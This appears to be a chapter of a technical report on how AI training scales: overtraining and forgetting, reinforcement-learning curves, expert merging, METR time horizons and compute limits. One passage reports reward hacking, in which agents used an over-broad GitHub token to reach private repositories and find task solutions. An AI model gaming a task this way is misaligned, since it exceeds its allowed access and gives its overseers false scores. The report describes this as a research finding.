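Greater size therefore seems to delay the problem without preventing it. Extrapolated to a trillion parameters, the formula gives about 540 trillion tokens, far more than any documented run has used. But it isn't clear whether to count all the parameters in a mixture of experts or only the active ones. DeepSeek's largest model has 49 billion active parameters, for which the formula gives about 45 trillion tokens, not much more than the 33 trillion the model was trained on. I wouldn't rely on either estimate, because the largest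 model in the experiments had 314 million parameters and the changes in learning speed were small.

The cause is also uncertain. The three smallest models declined even when they trained on all eight languages mixed together, so switching languages wasn't necessary for the decline. A falling learning rate can't be responsible, since the researchers held it constant after each warm-up. In some models the weights grew, many neurons became nearly inactive, or whole attention layers stopped distinguishing between tokens, but none of these changes matched the decline in every model. Possible remedies include stronger weight decay and periodically resetting inactive neurons, but the researchers did not test them.

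Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues treat catastrophic overtraining as a form of plasticity loss. Rofin and colleagues describe overtrained models as quicker both to learn new features and to forget old ones, which seems like the opposite. Learning too slowly and forgetting too much while learning may be two separate problems.

### Ways round retraining

Replay mixes some of the old training text into the new data, so the updates also have to keep the loss on the old text low. *Loss Smoothing for Stable Adaptation Under Distribution Shift* (2026) compared replay, and a gradual switch from the old loss to the new one, with ordinary fine-tuning on OLMo-1B checkpoints. Both methods reduced the damage from long pre-training while still teaching the new task well. *Replaying pre-training data improves fine-tuning* (2026) argues that replay also helps the fine-tuning itself. But if a fifth of each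 batch is old text, training on the same amount of new text takes 25% more computation. Outside developers may also not have the original text.

Model merging combines versions that developers have already fine-tuned:

merged weights = original + c₁ × (version 1 − original) + c₂ × (version 2 − original)

where c₁ and c₂ are chosen fractions. This needs no gradients and only a few operations per weight, about as much arithmetic as running a dense model on a couple of tokens. The K2 Team used merging to combine its five specialist models. Merging works only if the loss stays low between the versions. *The Butterfly Effect* (2025) found that small disturbances early in fine-tuning can lead to versions with a barrier of higher loss between them, and that longer pre-training sometimes makes this worse. If so, heavily trained models could be harder to merge, though the experiments didn't cover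 models anywhere near the K2 Team's size.

Putting the information in the prompt doesn't change the weights, so it causes no lasting forgetting. But the model has to process the information again for each request. Suppose a company wants a model to use a 10,000-token manual. Reading it takes 20,000 FLOP per active parameter each time, while training on it ten times takes 600,000, so fine-tuning uses less arithmetic in total after 30 requests, whatever the size of the model. Servers can store the processed manual and reuse it, which reduces the computation for each request. Ten passes may also be too few for the model to learn the manual reliably. The prompt is usually the better choice for information that changes often or is needed for only a few requests.

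### What rises with size and what falls

Even with LoRA, memory use grows in proportion to total parameters, and the arithmetic per token grows in proportion to active parameters. The frozen weights of a trillion-parameter model, stored at 16 bits each, alone fill 15 of the K2 Team's chips.

A LoRA adapter of fixed rank grows more slowly than the model it adapts. If a dense model's depth increases in proportion to its width, its parameter count grows as the cube of the width and the adapter's grows as the square, so a model ten times as large needs an adapter about 4.6 times as large. The number of trained parameters needed for a task may even fall in larger models, as it did in the Qwen models. *EvoLM* (2025) cites a related finding that the gains from fine-tuning depend more on model size than on the amount of pre-training data.

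Larger models can also train on more tokens before they lose plasticity, but fewer per parameter. By the formula above, the decline begins at 1,800 tokens per parameter for a model with 1 billion parameters and at about 1,300 for one with 7 billion. There isn't enough evidence to say whether larger models forget less, because none of these experiments applied the same fine-tuning to models across a wide range of sizes.

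## Does reinforcement learning scale as predictably as pre-training?

Engineers can predict the later part of a stable reinforcement learning run from its earlier part, but published tests extend only to about two or three times the computation used in the earlier part, and many training recipes fail before reaching that point. The predictions work best for mathematics. The best-tested formula also describes only one model at a time, whereas the pre-training laws cover models of many sizes.

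### From attempts to an update

The K2 Team and many other developers use variants of GRPO, one of the methods that evolution strategies beat on the Countdown task. In its basic form it works like this:

1. Give the model a problem and sample a group of answers, say 16.
2. Score each answer with a checking program, 1 for right and 0 for wrong.
3. Subtract the group's average score from each score and divide by the standard deviation. The result is the answer's advantage.
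4. Adjust the weights to make every token in the answers with a positive advantage more likely, and every token in the others less likely, in proportion to the advantage.

If 4 of the 16 answers are right, each right answer has an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one has an advantage of −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every advantage is zero, so the problem contributes nothing to the update.

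Every token in an answer gets the same advantage, so when an answer ends well, training makes any mistakes in it more likely too. Only averaging over many answers separates the useful steps from the accidental ones.

### One bit per attempt

A pass-or-fail score gives the most information, one bit, when the model succeeds half the time. If the model succeeds 1% of the time, the score gives 0.08 bits on average, because the result is nearly always the expected failure.

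In *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), Toby Ord compares how much information each token provides in reinforcement learning and in pre-training. He estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pre-training. In reinforcement learning, a reasoning attempt of 10,000 tokens provides at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is 30,000 times less. For an attempt of a million tokens, his guess at the length of a hard software task, the figure is 3 million times less than in pre-training.

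The estimate for pre-training is too high. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a loss of 1.974 is about 2.8 bits per token, but no model could learn to remove more than 0.23 bits of that. Counting only this learnable part, the gap for a 10,000-token attempt is closer to a factor of 2,000.

Each generated token also takes longer to process than a token in pre-training, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) points out. In pre-training, the whole text already exists, so a chip can process all its tokens together. When the model writes an answer, each token depends on the one before, so the chip has to read the weights from memory again for every token. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) used 64 of the 80 chips in a typical run only to generate answers.

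Ord accepts that his count is only an upper limit and that some bits are more useful than others. Whether a task succeeded nearly always matters, which is seldom true of the exact wording of a hasty online comment. The largest run by Khatri and colleagues made about 7,400 updates with 2,048 answers each, for a total of 15 million scores, or at most 1.9 megabytes. Yet by their own fit, it brought the model close to the best performance the recipe could reach. A few bits can improve a model a lot if they mainly select abilities it already has, as the 13-number adapters also suggest.

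### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours studying how performance grows with computation. In most experiments they trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems. Every 100 updates, they tested it on 1,000 problems held back from training, with 16 answers to each, and they fitted the results with

pass rate = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (M/C)^B)

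- C is the computation used so far, in GPU-hours.
- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the ceiling, which the pass rate approaches but never reaches.
- M is the computation at which the model has made half of its possible gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve rises around that point.

In the standard run, M was 2,542 GPU-hours and B was 1.92. The model therefore made half its gain in the first 2,542 GPU-hours, 79% after twice as many, 90% after 8,000 and 97% after 16,000.

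Curves fitted to the first 8,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 16,000. In the largest run, a curve fitted up to 50,000 GPU-hours matched the results up to 100,000. The curve predicted a ceiling of 64.5%, and the run leveled off near 65%. A power law, the usual choice for pre-training, predicted a ceiling of 100% when fitted to the same part of the run.

These tests were less demanding than they sound, because most of the gain came before the range being predicted. The fitted formula implies that the model in the largest run had made 93% of its gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and would reach 98% by 100,000. With a ceiling of 64.5%, that is a rise of at most about three percentage points. A test on Llama-4 Scout, a mixture of experts with 17 billion active parameters, extrapolated by a larger factor, from 16,000 GPU-hours to 45,000, but it also covered only about the last tenth of the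 gain.

The formula has no term for model size or the amount of training data, so changing either requires a new fit.

### What raises the ceiling

| Run | Ceiling | GPU-hours to half the gain |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with answers up to 14,000 tokens and 768 answers per update | 61.0% | 2,542 |
| Longer answers, with a limit of about 32,000 tokens | 64.5% | 11,272 |
| 2,048 answers per update | 64.5% | 10,909 |
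| Larger model (Llama-4 Scout) | 71.0% | 4,242 |

Three repeats of the standard run suggested a margin of error of two points on the ceiling. Longer answers and larger batches each raised the ceiling by more than that, but they took over four times as long to get halfway to it. A short experiment would therefore have favored the standard run, despite its lower ceiling.

Khatri and colleagues also changed parts of a simple baseline recipe. Using a different formula for turning scores into updates raised the ceiling a lot, and so did calculating the output layer in 32 bits, which raised it from 52% to 61%. Changing how they normalised the scores made little difference, and most other choices mainly affected how quickly the model approached the ceiling.

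When they started from the finished recipe and removed one improvement at a time, however, nearly every version had the same ceiling within the margin of error, and the versions differed mostly in speed. So 32-bit arithmetic doesn't add nine points to every recipe. The other improvements seem to make up for the missing one. The researchers keep them all because an improvement that is redundant in one model may matter in another. The 32-bit output layer, for example, still helped Llama-4 Scout.

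### A straight line or an S-curve?

Other developers use a simpler log-linear law, in which every tenfold increase in computation adds the same number of points to the score. This can't continue forever, because no score can exceed 100%, but it can approximate the middle of an S-curve, which looks almost straight when computation is on a logarithmic scale.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the two laws. They trained one copy of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on 48,000 mathematics problems and another on the same problems plus 5,000 coding ones. They fitted both laws to the first 200 updates, then continued training to update 350, by which point they had used nearly twice as much computation. The two fitted curves were often nearly indistinguishable up to update 200. After that, the mathematics-only model stayed closer to the straight line,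 while the model also trained on coding levelled off and the straight line increasingly overestimated its scores.

Predictions for mathematics were reliable up to twice the computation. Predictions for coding and planning were much less reliable because the scores fluctuated during training. In one respect, this was harder than Khatri and colleagues' test, because it used separate benchmarks instead of problems held back from the training set. Cheng and colleagues also proved that both laws approximate a simplified model of training, but only over a limited range, so the proof doesn't justify trusting either law far beyond the data.

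Neither law shows whether the model is learning anything new. Cheng and colleagues most often found that a trained model solved more problems than the original on its first attempt but fewer within 1,024 attempts, as one would expect if training mainly made the model repeat the methods it already used most. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, training raised the share of problems solved from 3.8% to 9.9% with one attempt and from 34% to 51% within 1,024. Reinforcement learning can therefore widen the range of problems a model solves in practice, especially where the model starts out weak.

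### How runs fail

Only recipes that stay stable follow smooth curves. The baseline used by Khatri and colleagues broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a recipe modelled on DeepSeek's after about 6,000. In both cases, the model's answers had grown so long that more and more of them were cut off at the length limit. With 768 answers per update, training usually became unstable once 10 to 15% were cut off, and performance didn't recover by itself. The remedy was to interrupt long reasoning by telling the model that time was up, so that it still gave an answer. With the finished recipe, fewer than 5% of answers were cut off for most of the run.

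Entropy measures how varied the model's choices are. Training makes successful answers more likely, but if this goes too far, **entropy collapses** and the model gives nearly the same answer every time. All the answers in a group then get the same score, so the model has nothing to learn from. This happened when the K2 Team applied its mathematics recipe to a later checkpoint of its 0.9-billion-parameter model, and performance fell. The team alternated between training on mathematics and coding, twice each, and mathematics scores began to improve again after the coding stage. When training two of the experts for its largest model, the team added a small reward for varied choices.

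Falling entropy isn't always a bad sign, since it fell in all the runs by Khatri and colleagues, including the best ones. Runs with 768 and 2,048 answers per update had nearly identical entropy at each step, but the runs with 2,048 did much better on other tests.

**Mismatched software.** Developers usually generate answers with one program and train with another. The two round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token. The answers may also come from weights that are several updates old. To correct for both, the training program weights each token by

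probability in training / probability when sampled

If the model gave a token a probability of 0.5 when it wrote the answer and 0.4 during training, the token gets a weight of 0.4 / 0.5, or 0.8. A rounding error in either probability distorts the update, so calculating the output layer in 32 bits helps. Developers also limit the weight so that a few tokens can't dominate the update, and the K2 Team capped it at 2. In DAPO, a popular method, changing the limit changed the performance ceiling. In CISPO, the method that Khatri and colleagues adopted, limits of 4, 5 and 8 worked about equally well.

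A model can also score well without doing the task, which is called reward hacking. The K2 Team gave its agents an access token for the code-hosting site GitHub so that they could make more requests. By mistake, the token also gave access to the team's private repositories, where agents found task solutions. A fitted curve wouldn't reveal this, because the score would rise just as it does when a model gets better at the task. The team also checked its finished model's successful attempts on a coding benchmark for this kind of cheating.

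A score can overstate improvement even without cheating. The K2 Team subtracted points for malformed requests to tools such as a search engine. Its expert for office work improved from 58.9% to 80.2% with the penalties counted and from 69.3% to 80.3% without them, so about half of the apparent gain came from avoiding penalties.

### Five experts, one model

The K2 Team trained five copies of its largest model separately and then merged them. The copies covered search, office work, tool use, scientific reasoning and following instructions, which included admitting when the model didn't know something. Each copy had its own settings. For example, the team sampled 128 attempts for each tool-use task but only 8 for each instruction-following task. Because the copies trained in parallel, this stage took 4.7 days, measured along the slowest path.

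Plain averaging would weaken what each of the five expert copies had learned. If only one copy changes a weight, by 0.001, the average changes by 0.0002. For most of the network, the team averaged each weight over only the copies that had changed it, which keeps the full 0.001. Every token passes through the attention layers and the shared expert, so all five copies had changed those matrices. For these, the team combined the changes in the directions in which each matrix stretches its inputs, and kept the original amounts of stretching. The copies were similar enough for this to work, since their directions had typically moved only 1.6 to 3.8 degrees from the original.

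| Benchmark | Before | Matching expert | Merged model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search (BrowseComp) | 59.2 | 62.5 | 68.1 |
| Customer service (τ³-Banking) | 11.0 | 24.0 | 19.5 |
| Office work (GDPval) | 45.2 | 58.7 | 59.3 |
| Expert questions (HLE) | 15.9 | 20.5 | 20.0 |
| Following instructions (IFBench) | 53.0 | 60.7 | 65.2 |
| Terminal tasks (Terminal-Bench 2.1) | 37.8 | none | 46.1 |

The merged model kept most of the gains and sometimes beat the experts, though it lost about a third of the improvement in customer service. *K2-Horizon* doesn't compare it with a single model trained on all five domains together, so the table can't show that separate training is better. Khatri and colleagues trained one model on mathematics and coding together, and its scores in both followed smooth curves.

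### Why longer tasks cost more

The K2 Team's search expert had to process a lot of text for each score. By the end of training, an average attempt contained 62,000 tokens, of which the model had written about 10,000. Most of the rest were search results. Each update used 2,048 attempts, or about 127 million tokens, and their scores provided at most 2,048 bits of information.

Agents also need a computing environment to work in. The K2 Team gave attempts their own isolated environments, called sandboxes, and ran up to thousands at once. The main limit on adding more was how quickly the cloud service could assign network addresses to new sandboxes.

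Attempts vary widely in length, so most chips sit idle if they all wait for the slowest attempt. For agentic tasks, the team let generation continue without pause and trained on attempts as they finished. When new weights arrived, unfinished attempts continued with them, so a single attempt could contain parts from different versions of the model. The team discarded attempts with any part more than five updates old.

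Length limits can also distort the results. The search expert's score rose from 55.4% to 61.8%, but this excludes attempts cut off at the limit of about 96,000 tokens, and the share of those attempts rose from 14% to 22%. If they count as failures, the score rose only from 47.6% to 47.9%.

Partial credit gives more information per attempt, and the team used it for office work and tool use. Ord doubts that a model could extract more than a few useful bits from a partial-credit score. Longer tasks would still give less information per token unless the scores became more detailed in proportion to the length.

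### Does it pay to keep scaling?

Ord made a separate argument, based on results instead of bits, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). OpenAI had published two charts of how o1, its first reasoning model, scored on competition mathematics problems. With 100 times the computation for reinforcement learning, the score rose from about 33% to 66%. With 100 times the computation for answering, it rose from about 20% to 80%. The reinforcement learning line is about half as steep, so the same gain takes twice as many tenfold increases in computation, or 10,000 times the computation instead of 100. Data for OpenAI's next reasoning model, o3, fit this pattern.

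He argues that reinforcement learning could improve models with little extra computation only because it started so small. Once it takes as much computation as pre-training, which a chart from xAI suggests was true of Grok 4, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning makes total training computation 5.5 times as large. He estimates that a gain like the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would need a million times more reinforcement learning. He concludes that further progress will have to come mainly from letting models think for longer, which costs money every time someone uses them.

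Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) agrees that the gains come largely through longer answers but questions both the 10,000-fold figure and whether the cost will last. The figure depends on slopes read from a few points on a company's charts, and better training recipes can change those slopes. In a comparison by Khatri and colleagues, the curve for their recipe was more than twice as steep as the one for GRPO. If a recipe doubled the slope of OpenAI's line, 100 times the computation would be enough for the same gain, but Khatri and colleagues' experiments were smaller and don't show that this would happen at OpenAI's scale.

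Epoch AI also estimates that the cost of reaching a fixed level of ability falls 5- to 10-fold a year. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, one OpenAI model needed about 43 million tokens to score 27% in April 2025, while another needed about 5 million that December. Because the newer model cost more per token, the total cost fell only about threefold over those eight months, or about fivefold a year. Existing abilities therefore become cheaper, but each new ability is still expensive at first.

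The million-fold figure has much weaker support than the 10,000-fold one, because it also relies on rough conversions between pre-training and thinking time. Ord expected perhaps another jump or two beyond GPT-5 before cheap scaling ended. Capabilities have kept improving since then, but companies have also changed their pre-training, data and recipes, so we can't tell from these gains how much reinforcement learning contributed.

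He also suspects that learning from so few bits makes models better at the tasks they practise without making them more capable in general. The evidence is mixed. When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen and Gemma models on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. The K2 Team's merged model improved on terminal tasks that none of its experts had trained for, though those tasks weren't entirely new because the office-work expert had practised running code and commands.

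## Will these methods hold for systems at human level and above?

Backpropagation and the optimiser work the same way whether a model is worse or better than people at a task. The methods could still fail for more capable systems if those systems have to be far larger than any trained so far, or if nobody can score their work reliably.

"Human level" can mean matching an average adult or the best experts, on one task or on everything people do at a computer. No system yet matches people at everything, but trained systems passed people on some single tasks years ago, as DeepMind's AlphaZero did at the board game Go. In November 2026, Zvi Mowshowitz reported in his weekly newsletter, *AI #196*, that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open since 1859. If the proof holds up, it goes beyond what any mathematician had managed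 alone.

### How close are current systems?

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures progress by the length of the tasks models can complete. It records how long skilled people take on each task, has AI models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve relating each model's success rate to the human time. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts it will succeed half the time.

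*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The Opus 4.6 figure is very uncertain, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of the hardest tasks METR had.

METR's original study, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and more recent estimates are closer to four months. At a doubling every four months, a 12-hour horizon would reach 2,000 hours, or one working year, in about two and a half years. Starting from 5 hours would take five months longer, and starting from 66 hours would take ten months less. These differences matter much less than whether the horizon measures what a year of real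 work requires.

There are good reasons to doubt that it does. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that a program can score every task, that none involves working with or against other agents, and that mistakes carry a penalty in few of them, all differences from real work that METR itself had listed. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, re-analysed results from 228 tasks and 26 models and found that tasks taking people 2 minutes were nearly as hard for AI as those taking 30. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

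Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show far shorter horizons on real research. By his account, OpenAI's internal horizon at 80% reliability also grew much more slowly from June to October 2026 than METR's trend implied. This evidence is useful, but employees may give models harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of their progress.

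METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), has since added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), some abilities kept improving exponentially, but models did worse on tasks that needed judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

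Epoch AI's capabilities index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, shows a similar split. Epoch AI reports that the index has recently grown by 14 points a year, compared with only 6 for models that don't reason at length. But its *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found the faster progress mostly in programming and mathematics, where programs can check answers. The index also has no mark for human level, and *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that no measure of AI ability has equal steps like those on a thermometer. Ten more points could be a large improvement on one part of the scale and a small one on another.

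### From lower loss to new abilities

Gwern Branwen made the best-known case for extrapolation in his 2020 essay *The Scaling Hypothesis*. GPT-3 was 117 times as large as GPT-2, and its loss still fell as forecast. It could learn a new task from a few examples in its prompt, which nobody had designed it to do. Branwen proposed that intelligence needs only simple networks and learning algorithms, trained at a large enough scale on varied enough data.

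His explanation is that small networks trained on little data rely on shortcuts. A network can memorise many sums, but not every sum in a huge collection of text. With enough examples, a general method for addition lowers the loss further and uses less of the network's capacity than memorising the answers would.

The claim that loss keeps falling has held up well. In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, chief scientist Jakub Pachocki gives pre-training losses on OpenAI's own code of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and 0.76 for a recent model. The drop from 0.99 to 0.76 means that the typical probability given to the correct token rose from 37% to 47%.

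It's much harder to predict abilities from the loss. Pachocki writes that the model with a loss of 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics, but that it was "not at all clear a priori" which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more major abilities at a loss of around 0.68 to 0.70 but doesn't know what they will be. Branwen asked in 2020 how anyone could predict which abilities would emerge and when, and OpenAI still can't predict this six years later.

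A smooth improvement can produce a sudden new ability when a task has many steps. Suppose a task needs 100 correct steps. A model that gets each step right 97% of the time finishes 5% of such tasks. At 99% it finishes 37%, and at 99.9% it finishes 90%. To predict this jump, researchers would need to know how many steps the task takes and how reliable the model will be at each, but the average loss over all text measures neither.

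Abilities can also improve while the loss hardly changes. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's figures show little difference in loss between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Yet by Lee's figures, GPT-5.2's time horizon was about 6 hours, some 90 times GPT-4's. Most of that gain must have come from post-training and longer reasoning. The losses are not perfectly comparable because OpenAI changed its tokenizer between the two models, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is partly an artefact of measurement.

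Past results suggest that larger, better-trained models will be more capable overall, but they give little basis for predicting when a model will be able to do a particular job.

### A brain-sized training run

People often argue that the human brain proves a very large learner can be trained. The brain has around 10¹⁴ synapses, the connections between neurons. If a dense model had one parameter for each and followed the twenty-token rule, it would need

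10¹⁴ × 20 = 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens

6 × 10¹⁴ × (2 × 10¹⁵) = 1.2 × 10³⁰ FLOP

That is 2,400 times Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, the largest estimate it has published. If training computation kept growing fivefold a year from that run in July 2025, it would reach this level in mid-2030. According to Epoch AI, the largest known AI data centre has the computing power of 1.5 million H100 chips. Running at 40% of its maximum speed, it would need about 63 years to do this much computation.

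The corrected Chinchilla formula puts this model's loss only 0.012 above the minimum. This gap is smaller than the uncertainty in the minimum, so we can't tell from the formula how much further the loss could fall.

A parameter isn't equivalent to a synapse, though. A dense model uses every parameter for every token, while a synapse passes on a signal only when its neuron fires, perhaps a couple of times a second or less. A model's weights also start random, but a brain starts with structure that evolution has shaped.

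Daniel Dewey's *Fermi estimate of future training runs* (2021) notes that the human genome holds only about 750 million bytes, far too few for evolution to have specified the brain's 10¹⁴ synapses one by one. A much smaller model might therefore do as well as the brain.

Dewey compared computation instead. He took an estimate that the brain does the equivalent of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second and assumed that a model uses about 10 FLOP per parameter each time it runs. After a small correction for efficient training, he concluded that 2 × 10¹² to 2 × 10¹⁶ parameters should be enough to match anything a brain can do in one second. He meant this as an upper bound. With 20 tokens per parameter, training a model at the bottom of his range takes about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, roughly the same as training Grok 4, and a model at the top takes 100 million times as much.

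The comparison is even looser for sparse models. Suppose a mixture of experts has 10¹⁴ parameters and uses one in 32 of them for each token. Vladimir Nesov's *Slowdown After 2028*, a forecast from 2025, cites a finding that such a model should get about six times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense one. At 120 tokens per active parameter, training would take about 7 × 10²⁷ FLOP, or 14 times Grok 4's total, compared with 2,400 times for a dense model of the same size. The sparse model would have as many parameters as the brain has synapses, but nobody knows whether it would be as capable as the dense one.

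### Lifetimes and training horizons

A growing child learns from far less experience than Grok 4 did. In a 2020 draft report, Ajeya Cotra estimated that simulating a brain for 30 years would take about 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP per second for 10⁹ seconds). Training Grok 4 took about 500 times as much. Even when Cotra multiplied her estimate by 1,000 to allow for computers being less efficient than brains, the result was only twice Grok 4's total.

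Cotra gave this "lifetime anchor" a weight of only 5%. One reason was that companies could already have afforded such a run, or one not much larger, and had not produced a transformative system. Another was the training horizon, meaning how much activity a model must go through for each useful piece of feedback. In her framework,

training FLOP = pieces of feedback × seconds of activity for each × FLOP per second

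In pre-training, feedback comes with every token, which we can count as one second of activity. If the brain-sized model got feedback only once an hour but still needed 2 × 10¹⁵ pieces of it, training would take 3,600 times as much computation, or 4.3 × 10³³ FLOP. Cotra thought transformative tasks probably had long horizons, because they might depend on abilities such as planning, whose results take time to appear.

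Developers have partly avoided this problem by teaching most abilities through pre-training, where feedback is immediate, and using far fewer long attempts afterwards. Dewey similarly argued that a model could learn short steps of thought and then chain them together. The 12-hour horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that this can work for long tasks, but it is still unclear whether a model can learn to run a year-long project in the same way.

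Steven Byrnes replied to Cotra in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021) that if the brain uses a fundamentally different learning algorithm from deep networks, the scaling laws for deep networks would not predict how much experience a brain-like system needs. Implementing the brain's algorithm directly should also take less computation than simulating neurons, just as a computer can multiply two numbers much faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator. He thought it plausible (a probability above 25%) that training such a system would cost under $10 million.

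Byrnes presented these as assumptions that he didn't fully believe, and nobody knew the algorithm. But his argument exposes a gap in the appeal to the brain. The brain proves that some procedure can train a learner of that size, but not that backpropagation, AdamW and transferred learning rates can. If Byrnes's assumptions are right, human-level systems could be cheap to train, but with methods other than today's.

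### Data, power and building time

In 2024, Epoch AI estimated how large a training run could be by 2030, assuming that companies would be willing to spend hundreds of billions of dollars.

| Constraint | Available to one developer by 2030 | Largest run it allows (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Power at one site | 1 to 5 gigawatts | 10²⁸ to 3 × 10²⁹ |
| Power across several US sites | 2 to 45 gigawatts | 2 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³⁰ |
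| Chips | Equivalent of 20 to 400 million H100s | 10²⁹ to 5 × 10³⁰ |
| Data | 400 trillion to 20 quadrillion tokens | 6 × 10²⁸ to 2 × 10³² |

Taking these together with the delays in moving data between chips, Epoch AI concluded that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ FLOP would probably be feasible. That would train a dense model with about 41 trillion parameters, less than half as many as the brain-sized model, on 820 trillion tokens. Training the brain-sized model would take six times as much computation. By Epoch AI's method, it would need about 34 gigawatts of power, close to Epoch AI's estimate of the total capacity of all US data centres in 2024.

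Epoch AI expected power to be the first constraint developers reached. There might be enough data for a brain-sized run, since the 2 × 10¹⁵ tokens it needs fall within the estimated range, but only if developers also use images, audio and video and repeat some of the data.

Nesov is more pessimistic about text. A sparse model trained with 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP would need about 1,400 trillion tokens at the ratio he expects. He suggests that developers might have 100 trillion and repeat them 14 times. He cites experiments in which repeating data up to about five times worked almost as well as using new data, and repeating it up to 15 times was still somewhat useful. So the shortage would make training less efficient before it stopped progress. Synthetic text could also help.

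Building more capacity also takes longer as projects grow. In a later analysis, Epoch AI estimated that buying tens of thousands of chips takes about half a year, constructing a data centre one to two years, and building a new chip factory four to five. Each tenfold increase in a company's computing capacity adds roughly a year to the time between planning and use. On the trend at the time, a company would have had a trillion-dollar cluster around 2030, but longer waits would delay it to around 2035. Training runs could keep growing for another year or two, because companies can devote a larger share of their chips to them.

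These waits can be shorter than usual. xAI built the first phase of its Colossus data centre in 122 days, and companies can apply for permits before they have all the money. Epoch AI still expected a slowdown, because investors would want to see returns from one expansion before paying for the next.

Nesov forecasts a longer slowdown in the growth of computation. He calculated that training systems could become about 2,000 times as powerful between 2022 and 2028, when one would cost around $140 billion. If spending then stopped growing, computation would increase only as fast as chips got cheaper, which he put at 1.4-fold a year. Another 2,000-fold increase would then take 22 years, until about 2050. It would take 19 years at the 1.49-fold annual improvement that Epoch AI has measured since 2023.

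The forecast applies only if AI hasn't become a transformative commercial success by then. If it has, companies could keep increasing their spending for a while, but they'd eventually reach the limits on power and chip factories. One reader pointed out that existing chips would still be useful for finding better methods, so progress might not slow noticeably until 2031 or 2032.

Better methods could make up for some of the missing computation. METR spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal research and reported in November 2026 that benchmark scores for its models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, METR was confident that faster growth in training computation hadn't caused this and attributed most of the acceleration to AI's help with research. Rodriguez explains in *Is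 Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that the finding covers tasks that are easy to measure, and that Anthropic removed most of the reasoning about AI's share of the acceleration from the public version of the report. Anthropic's computing capacity also kept growing throughout, so the result doesn't show how fast methods would improve if that growth stopped.

### Is text the wrong thing to learn from?

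Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, objects to the approach itself. According to a reader's summary in the comments on Nesov's forecast, he argues that people learn from a great deal of sensory experience before they learn language, while language models start with text. Next-token prediction suits text because there are few enough possible tokens (65,536, for example) for a model to give each one a probability.

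Video is very different because even a tiny frame of 64 by 64 pixels, with 256 shades of grey, has about 10⁹⁸⁶⁴ possible versions. LeCun argues that brains predict a simplified internal description of what they will see, rather than every detail. It isn't yet clear how to train a machine to do this efficiently.

A model can predict a frame one piece at a time instead of listing every possible frame. *The Scaling Hypothesis* mentions an OpenAI model, iGPT, that did this for images with the same basic design as GPT. But this uses a lot of computation on details that may not matter. The mathematical results suggest that learning mainly from text isn't a barrier to reaching human level in fields that people can express in symbols, but they provide little evidence about physical work. LeCun's objection concerns what a model would learn, so he could be right even if every run finished without a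 loss spike.

### How far beyond the tests?

By the earlier formula for parameter counts, a dense model with 10¹⁴ parameters could have 1,000 layers and a width of about 91,000. When researchers repeated the learning-rate search at a larger size, the widths they covered differed by at most a factor of eight. The largest comparison of Muon with AdamW used a 72-billion-parameter mixture of experts, and the difference between the two optimizers may change with size. Predictions for reinforcement learning extended to only two or three times the computation used to fit them.

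Deeper networks have less room for error. If each layer enlarged a signal by 1%, the signal would grow 1.8-fold over 60 layers but about 21,000-fold over 1,000. Residual connections make such growth less likely but don't rule it out.

Some earlier jumps in scale went well. Byrnes believed that OpenAI trained GPT-3 at full length only once, with settings extrapolated from smaller models. But NVIDIA's recipe ran into trouble even though the model grew less than fivefold. Developers also don't have to reach the brain-sized run in one jump. That run needs a little over three tenfold increases in computation beyond Grok 4, and they can refit their rules after each one.

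Engineers can keep these methods working in larger systems only by testing carefully at every stage, and they can run the fewest tests at the largest stages. A few protections don't need refitting. For example, the limit on mixing in DeepSeek's hyper-connections follows from a proof that holds at any depth. Learning rates and batch sizes, however, come from fitted curves, and engineers should expect to correct them along the way.

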